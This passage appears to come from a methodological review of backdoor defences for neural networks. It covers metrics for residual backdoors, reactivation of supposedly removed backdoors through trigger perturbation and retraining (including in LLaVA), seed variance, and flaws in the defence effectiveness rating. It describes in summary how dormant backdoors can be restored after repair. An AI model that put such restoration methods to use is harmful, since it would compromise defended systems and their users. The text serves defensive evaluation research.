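$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_D^{(l)} - S_C^{(l)}}{1 - S_C^{(l)}}.$$

The victim scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. If a repaired model has a similarity of 0.8 at some layer and the clean model has 0.5, that layer contributes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

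The coefficient stayed high for many repaired models with an ASR near zero. It was especially high for FST and lower for I-BAU, SAU and FT-SAM, which train the model to resist disturbances. FST's high coefficient fits its method, because resetting the last layer can cut the link between the backdoor's internal signal and the target class while leaving most of the signal in place.

A high coefficient may also reflect a resemblance to the victim that has nothing to do with the backdoor, because the repaired model starts from the victim's weights while the clean model was trained separately. Computing the same score on neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much of the resemblance is general. The coefficient requires the trigger, the victim and a clean model, so it suits researchers rather than defenders in the field.

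Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore checked whether the traces could still affect the model's answers. They made small changes to the original trigger and measured ASR again on models repaired by six methods. On CIFAR-10, the changed trigger raised ASR by an average of 76.9 points when they had access to the weights and 43.0 points when they could only query the model. For most attacks, the coefficient was strongly correlated with the ASR obtained with access to the weights, which suggests that it measures something relevant.

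However, the paper also measured the floor by attacking models that never had a backdoor, and it is high. These are the ASRs in percent:

| Network and data | Clean model, weights known | Repaired models, weights known | Clean model, queries only | Repaired models, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
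| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |
| Average | 61.7 | 79.3 | 41.4 | 53.4 |

On average, the attack success rate was 17.6 points higher on repaired models than on clean ones when the attacker knew the weights, and 12.0 points higher when the attacker could only query the model. Most of the attacks' success would have occurred without a backdoor. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the difference with queries alone was only 3 points.

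Even that may be too high, because some of the repairs had failed before the attack. Neural Cleanse left four of the seven backdoors fully active, so those four did not need reactivating. Among the four repairs with an average ASR below 7%, the query attack's average on CIFAR-10 is 58.5%, against 57.0% for the clean model. The excess over the clean model on Tiny ImageNet is 27 to 31 points, which is much better evidence of surviving backdoors. The relearning test is more convincing than either result, because the ASR of its clean models stayed close to zero.

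### Follow-up tests in 2026

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relearning test on ANP, SAU and BTI-DBF, a method that reconstructs the trigger. Retraining raised ASR above 80% in most cases, while clean models were again resistant to it.

They treat the model's history as three tasks learned in turn: the ordinary task, the backdoor and the repair. Neural networks tend to forget an earlier task when a later one uses the same features in a conflicting way. A thorough repair should therefore overlap as much as possible with the backdoor, to overwrite it, and as little as possible with the ordinary task. This explains why reconstructing the wrong trigger can lower ASR yet leave the original backdoor easy to restore. It also points to a weakness in PAM, which relies on triggers reconstructed by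 BTI-DBF and so is affected by that method's errors. Their own repair, BI-BAU, searches for disturbances that imitate the backdoor while preserving the image's content, and they report that ASR stays low after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) examined the same question in a model that combines images and text, retraining repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by fine-pruning or by CLP, another pruning method, regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples. ASR rose considerably more slowly in models repaired by the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, which removes particular directions from the weights.

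The paper concludes that pruning suppresses the backdoor and that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild it from scratch. The comparison includes the unrepaired victim but not a model that never had a backdoor, which is needed to show how ASR rises when an attacker starts from scratch. In the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark, about 200 poisoned examples were enough to give the same model an ASR close to 100% for some triggers. A high ASR at the upper end of the range of examples may therefore be no evidence about the repair. The results at 10 and 50 examples are more informative, and retraining a clean LLaVA on the same examples would show how much of the rise in ASR comes from the old backdoor.

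## Repeating the runs and ranking defences

Training a model twice with different random seeds produces two different sets of weights, and a defence can remove the backdoor from one and leave it in the other. Clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) from a single run don't show how often this happens. They also aren't enough to rank two defences, because repeating the experiment may change the order.

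### Test-set error and variation between runs

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, of which 9,000 are outside the target class. Suppose a repaired model assigns 5% of those 9,000 to the target class when they carry the trigger. If we treat the images as a random sample, the standard error of this ASR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{9000}} \approx 0.0023,$$

or 0.23 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 5.5%. The interval describes how the same model would do on other images of the same kind. It gives no information about a model trained with a new seed.

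Abad and colleagues measured the variation between runs in one setting. They ran ten trials of each defence on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 network and the BadNets patch on 0.5% of the training images. CA was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences tested.

The earlier simplified model of a repair suggests why ASR can vary so much more than CA. If one run of a repair leaves the trigger's effect, $k$, at 3 and another leaves it at 5, CA is 100% in both runs, but ASR is 0% in the first and 50% in the second.

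The low poisoning rate may also have contributed to the variation in ASR across the ten trials. Wu and colleagues note that attack results often fluctuate widely between repeats because attackers usually choose the images to poison at random. When they compared four ways of choosing images, the method affected ASR at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%. ASR might therefore be steadier at higher rates.

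More test images can't make up for too few runs. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true ASR between runs, $p$ its average, $R$ the number of runs and $m$ the number of triggered inputs in each. If every run uses its own test inputs, the standard error of the average ASR is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rm}}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 5% and $s$ is 5 points. One run tested on 9,000 inputs has a standard error of 5.0 points, nearly all of it from the first term. Ten runs tested on 100 inputs each have a standard error of 1.7 points, with a ninth as many inputs in total. Pang, Zhang and colleagues' *TROJANZOO*, an early platform for comparing attacks and defences, used the second layout, with ten backdoored models per setting and 100 pairs of clean and triggered inputs per model.

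### What counts as a repetition

Chance enters an evaluation at several points. The attacker picks which examples to poison, training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, the defender draws a set of clean examples, and many defences make random choices of their own. A repetition captures only the steps that the researcher runs again:

| What the researcher repeats | Variation that the results include |
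|---|---|
| The test, with new inputs | Test-set error |
| The repair, on one fixed victim | Also the clean examples and the repair's own randomness |
| The full run | Also the choice of poisoned examples and the training of the victim |

Song and colleagues repaired one fixed victim three times for each combination of data set, network, attack and target class. This suited their question, because every repair started from the same accuracy in each class. But if that victim's backdoor happens to be easy to remove, all three repairs will succeed, and their agreement will be little evidence of how the defence would do on another victim. Abad and colleagues call their repeats "independent trials", which could mean ten victims or ten defences of one victim, so papers should state which steps were repeated.

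Full runs can also reveal that the attack sometimes fails. Xu and colleagues trained eleven WaNet victims with BackdoorBench's supplied settings, and three of them never acquired a strong backdoor. Before any defence, the ASRs of these three were 36.9%, 64.1% and 75.1%, while those of the other eight were between 93.8% and 98.8%. All eleven had normal CA, so only a test with the trigger could tell them apart. The attack worked in all eleven runs when the learning rate fell during training.

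A researcher who trained a single victim model with the supplied settings would have had about a one in four chance of getting a weak backdoor, which would have left any defence less to remove. Each run therefore needs its own ASR measurement before the defence is applied, and the paper should count failed attacks separately from successful defences.

Even repeated full runs show only how much results vary within one training recipe. Xu and colleagues applied fine-tuning with the same settings to BadNets victims from two programs. It removed the backdoor in all 11 runs with BackdoorBench, leaving an average ASR of 1.5%, but in only 1 of 8 runs with their own code, leaving an average of 36.9%. BackdoorBench had trained its victims for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and their code had used 40 epochs at 0.1. When they trained three new victims by BackdoorBench's full recipe, five of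 the six defences they tried worked, including fine-tuning, but copying only the learning rate was not enough. A confidence interval from eleven seeds applies to new seeds of the same recipe, so a defence that succeeds in all eleven could still fail on a victim trained with someone else's recipe.

### Success counts beside the mean

Neural Cleanse removed the BadNets backdoor in 8 of Xu and colleagues' 11 full runs, where removal means an ASR of 5% or less. If 8/11 is its true success rate, the probability that three independent runs all succeed is

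$$\left(\frac{8}{11}\right)^3 \approx 0.38.$$

So a paper with three runs would have a 38% chance of reporting no failures for a defence that fails more than a quarter of the time. The true failure rate is uncertain, since three failures in eleven runs give a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 61%.

We can also ask what a perfect record rules out. If a defence fails with probability $f$, it succeeds in all of $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-f)^n$. The largest failure rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

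$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For three successes out of three, it is 63%. The bound falls slowly as the number of runs grows:

| Runs, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Running every combination of attack, defence and network 59 times would take a lot of computing time. Researchers can instead compare many combinations with a few runs each, then repeat the ones their main claims depend on. In either case, they can report the number of successes and the interval next to the average.

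The average alone can mislead in both directions. These results come from 14 full runs with Xu and colleagues' own code, again on BadNets, with ASR in percent:

| Defence | Runs with ASR of 5% or less | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, 30% of channels | 14 of 14 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| NAD | 13 of 14 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% of channels | 10 of 14 | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3 | 91.4 |

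NAD's average ASR of 2.2% is close to the 1.6% above it, but one victim stayed at 13.8%. Fine-pruning with 20% of channels usually worked, but one victim was far above the 5% limit and the average was just over it.

Abad and colleagues also recommend reporting the spread of results, using the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient of variation is awkward for ASR because it is the same for a mean and standard deviation of 1% as for a mean and standard deviation of 40%, though only the second would worry a defender. The standard deviation also describes ASR poorly when most runs are near zero and a few are high. With 14 runs or fewer, a paper can print every value.

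A success count also needs a condition on CA, because a ruined model can have a low ASR. Xu and colleagues count a repair of an image classifier as successful only if CA stays within 20 points of the victim's. They added this condition after an early version of their ANP code reduced some models to a CA of 10%, and those models still met the ASR rule for success. Most users would find a 20-point loss unacceptable, so the condition only screens out ruined models.

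Leaving failed runs out of an average changes what it means. Song and colleagues averaged only the repairs that reduced ASR to 10% or less. Fewer than three repairs qualified in 7 of their 48 combinations, and only one qualified in three of those. For example, the ASR of 9.45% for NAD against WaNet on CIFAR-100 comes from a single repair, because the other two missed the limit. They report the number of qualifying repairs, so a careful reader can see this.

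Such selection also affects CA. In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, the average loss of CA was 2.51 points over the successful runs and 2.11 over all runs. The failed runs probably included many weak repairs that hardly changed the model. A defender who doesn't yet know whether the repair will work should expect to lose 2.11 points, or 2.51 if it succeeds.

### The defence effectiveness rating

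To rank defences, many researchers combine the two numbers in a defence effectiveness rating (DER). The 2023 paper on FT-SAM introduced it, and BackdoorBench adopted it. Let $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ be the ASR before the defence minus the ASR after it, and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ the same difference for CA, both as fractions. Then

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}.$$

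The score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Here it is for four invented cases, with CA and ASR in percent:

| Case | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair | 93 | 91 | 100 | 2 | 0.980 |
| Untouched victim | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 0.500 |
| Weak, harmless repair | 93 | 93 | 100 | 84 | 0.580 |
| Ruined model | 93 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.585 |

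The ruined model, which only guesses among ten classes, scores $(1 - 0.83 + 1)/2 = 0.585$. This is higher than the working model it replaced, and slightly higher than a repair that lowered attack success somewhat without reducing clean accuracy.

The problem is worse on harder tasks, where CA starts lower. If a defence cut the CA of Wu and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet network from 57.8% to 0.5%, the level of random guessing, and its ASR from 100% to zero, its DER would be 0.71.

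When neither number moves in the unexpected direction, DER is closely related to the defender's utility from *Fine-Pruning*, which was CA minus ASR. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + (\text{CA}_{\text{after}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}) - (\text{CA}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{before}})}{2}.$$

All defences tested on one victim share the same starting values, so DER ranks them exactly as CA minus ASR would, with equal weight on each. On the victim in the table, a repair that leaves a CA of 92% and an ASR of 8% has a DER of 0.955, and one that leaves 86% and 1% has a DER of 0.960. The second ranks higher because it lowers ASR by seven more points and CA by only six more.

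Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the model is used. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs it receives carry the trigger, and one successful attack does $h$ times as much harm as one ordinary mistake. Ignoring other errors on triggered inputs, the benefit of a repair per input is

$$q h \Delta_{\text{ASR}} - (1-q)\Delta_{\text{CA}}.$$

The two changes have equal weight only if $qh = 1-q$. If one input in 1,000 carries the trigger, $h$ would have to be 999. The right weights for a photo organiser and an access-control system could differ by orders of magnitude, but DER uses the same weights for both.

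DER also depends on how strong the attack was. A repair that removes a backdoor completely and leaves CA unchanged scores $(\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} + 1)/2$. For the WaNet victim with an initial ASR of 36.9%, a perfect repair would score 0.68. Averages over attacks or poisoning rates can therefore fall because the backdoors were weak, even if the defence removed all of them.

### Gains in clean accuracy that DER hides

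Because of the second maximum in the formula, any rise in CA counts as no change. A repair that raises CA from 91% to 94% gets the same DER as one that leaves it at 91%, if their ASRs are equal.

Xu and colleagues checked how often this matters by calculating DER for five defences from BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which lists accuracies but not DER. For the three attacks with undertrained victim models, CA rose after the defence in 13 of 15 results, and each rise counted as zero loss in DER. For five attacks with fully trained victim models that had no other problems, CA rose in none of the 25 results.

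One reason to ignore such gains is that a defence shouldn't get credit for finishing the victim's training. But a reader who sees only the DER can't tell that CA rose, and the rise is the sign that something was wrong with the victim. Reporting whether CA rose or fell, and by how much, would show this.

Because of the maximum, the DER also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose CA rises by two points in one run and falls by two in another. If we average CA first, the loss is zero. If we calculate DER for each run and then average, the losses are zero and two points, which average to one point and lower the DER by 0.005. The second method thus counts random variation as a loss, and the loss is larger for defences whose results vary more. A paper should state which order it used, especially if the leading defences are only a few thousandths apart.

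### Trade-off curves and minimum accuracy

Most repairs have a setting that controls their strength, such as the share of neurons to prune. DER scores one setting at a time. A trade-off curve shows the CA and ASR at every setting. In this invented example, the victim has a CA of 93% and an ASR of 100%:

| Defence and strength | CA (%) | ASR (%) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 92.5 | 30 | 0.848 |
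| A, medium | 91.5 | 12 | 0.933 |
| A, strong | 90.0 | 9 | 0.940 |
| B, weak | 92.0 | 45 | 0.770 |
| B, medium | 90.5 | 10 | 0.938 |
| B, strong | 86.0 | 1 | 0.960 |

B has the higher best DER, at 0.960. A user who needs a CA of at least 91% would still choose A, because its ASR is then 12% and B's is 45%. If the minimum is 90%, A's ASR is only one point lower. Only a user who can accept a CA of 86% should prefer B. The curves cross, so the better defence depends on the lowest CA a user can accept, and no single ranking can show this.

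Pang and colleagues similarly argue that ASR and the drop in CA, measured at one point, don't show how well an attack can trade one for the other. They varied the share of poisoned training data, kept the drop in CA below 3%, and plotted ASR against that drop. They summarised each curve by the area under it.

The paper's version of the area has two problems for ranking. First, it rescales each attack's ASR and loss of CA to run from 0 to 1, which removes the actual levels, so an attack whose ASR rises from 10% to 20% can have the same area as one whose ASR rises from 10% to 100%. Second, the direction of the scale is confusing. The paper treats a smaller area as a sign that the attacker gains more ASR for a given loss of CA, and it describes the area for IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together, as the smallest, but its figure gives IMC 0.966, the largest of the seven.

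For defences, an unscaled area over a stated range is easier to interpret. Over a range of zero to three points of CA loss, this is the average of the lowest ASR that the defence can reach at each permitted loss. In the example, it is 33% for A and 58% for B. The choice of range still matters, because a range that includes useless models would give defences credit for their results on those models. The curve also shows what a defence could achieve, but not which setting a defender without the trigger would pick.

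A minimum CA is simpler. Defences below it are excluded, and the rest are ranked by ASR. This prevents a model that only guesses from ranking first, and the minimum can come from the application, such as the accuracy below which a product would be withdrawn. A small change in the minimum can change the ranking abruptly, as it does between 90% and 86% in the example, so results at two or three minimums are more informative than results at one. With repeated runs, researchers also need to decide whether the average or every run must meet the minimum.

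### The case for a single score

A table of curves is hard to use when there are many attacks and data sets. BackdoorBench covers 11,492 pairings of an attack and a defence, counting each data set, network and poisoning rate separately. Wu and colleagues used a heat map of DER to find patterns in these results. For example, most defences scored well against BadNets, while scores against Blended were low on all four data sets.

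A single score can also compare defences that work in different ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) propose a filter that flags an input if a set of trusted examples can't account for the model's answer to it. They compared it with other filters and with repairs. Repairs have no detection rate, so they used DER, and for filters they counted a rejected clean input as a mistake and a rejected triggered input as a failed attack. Over 25 combinations of attack and data set, the best version of their filter that judges inputs one at a time had an average DER of 0.928. STRIP, the best existing method in the comparison, averaged 0.833.

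The same results show how much an average DER can conceal. These are the scores of two older defences on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABL |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.500 | 0.859 |
| BPP | 0.500 | 0.457 |
| LF | 0.500 | 0.366 |
| SIG | 0.500 | 0.748 |
| SSBA | 0.959 | 0.916 |
| TrojanNN | 0.519 | 0.124 |
| WaNet | 0.500 | 0.389 |
| Average | 0.568 | 0.551 |

Neural Cleanse and ABL have nearly the same average but behave very differently. Neural Cleanse scored exactly 0.500 on five attacks, the score of a backdoored model that has not been changed, probably because its detector found no backdoor in those models. ABL did well on three attacks but scored below 0.5 on the other four, which can happen only if CA falls by more than ASR does. Its 0.124 on TrojanNN means that CA fell by at least 75 points. A defender might accept a method that often has no effect, but not one that sometimes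 causes such a large loss of accuracy.

Filters have an advantage in this comparison. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the rejection threshold that gave each filter its highest DER, and finding that threshold requires the trigger. A filter can always reject nothing and score 0.5, so its best score cannot be lower. STRIP scored exactly 0.500 on WaNet. A repair with fixed settings can score below 0.5, as ABL's results show. The comparison with STRIP is fairer, because both filters had their thresholds chosen in the same way. As the paper suggests, a defender could instead set the threshold to reject, say, 5% of trusted inputs. Scores at that threshold would be closer to what users would get.

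Filters that perform differently can also have the same DER. If ASR and CA both start at 100%, a filter that catches 86% of triggered inputs and rejects no clean ones scores 0.93. So does one that catches 95% of triggered inputs and rejects 9% of clean ones. DER is useful for sorting a large table, but choosing between these two filters requires CA and ASR.

### Deciding whether a difference in rank is real

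Two defences tested on the same victims should be compared run by run. If both score lower on a difficult victim, subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation they share. Xu and colleagues did this for five repairs on the 13 full runs in which all five removed the BadNets backdoor. The repairs' average DERs ranged only from 0.952 to 0.974, but the differences were consistent enough across runs to be statistically significant for all ten pairs.

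That ranking covers only victims on which every repair works. NAD came second with 0.968, but the ranking excluded the one run of the 14 in which NAD failed. When Xu and colleagues included all 14 runs, NAD and fine-pruning with 30% of channels were within 0.000004 of each other in one version of the score, so whether NAD was clearly ahead or tied depended on a single run.

Small differences can also be due to chance. Xu and colleagues ranked eight defences against WaNet by DER, first with the supplied training schedule and then with the corrected one. Three of the 28 pairs changed order. The defences in each of these pairs had not been distinguishable across runs with the supplied schedule, so there had been no good reason to rank either one higher. A table could show such pairs as tied, or give each defence a range of possible ranks.

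Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a different test to compare their best one-at-a-time filter with STRIP across the 25 combinations of attack and data set, and got a p-value of 0.026. This is evidence that their filter's advantage extends over many attacks. But the combinations aren't fully independent because they share data sets, and the test doesn't measure how the results would vary with newly trained victims. Testing both filters on several victims for each combination would show whether the advantage also holds from one run to the next.
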